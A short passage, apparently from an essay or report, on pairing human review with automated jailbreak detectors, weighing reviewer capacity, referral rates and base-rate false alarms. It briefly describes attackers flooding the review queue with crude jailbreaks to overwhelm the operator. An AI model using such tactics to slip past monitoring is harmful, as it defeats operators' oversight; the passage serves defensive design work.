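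Human review can take hours, which for many users is as bad as a refusal. Staff time also limits how low the lower threshold can be set. If the service with a million inputs a day had reviewers for only 1,000 of them, it could refer at most 0.1% of its traffic, which is as strict as a tight block budget. Attackers could fill the review queue with crude jailbreaks, forcing the operator to pass, block or delay everything else the detector referred. Axelsson's worry about a security officer who stops paying attention to alarms applies here too, since over 99% of the referrals in the example based on the audit would be harmless.

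Human review is more practical after an automated cascade has removed most false alarms. At the 0.05% rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured, the service would flag about 500 inputs a day, few enough for a small team to read. Most users wouldn't wait for a reviewer's decision, so the team would do more good by using its findings to correct the thresholds than by clearing individual requests.
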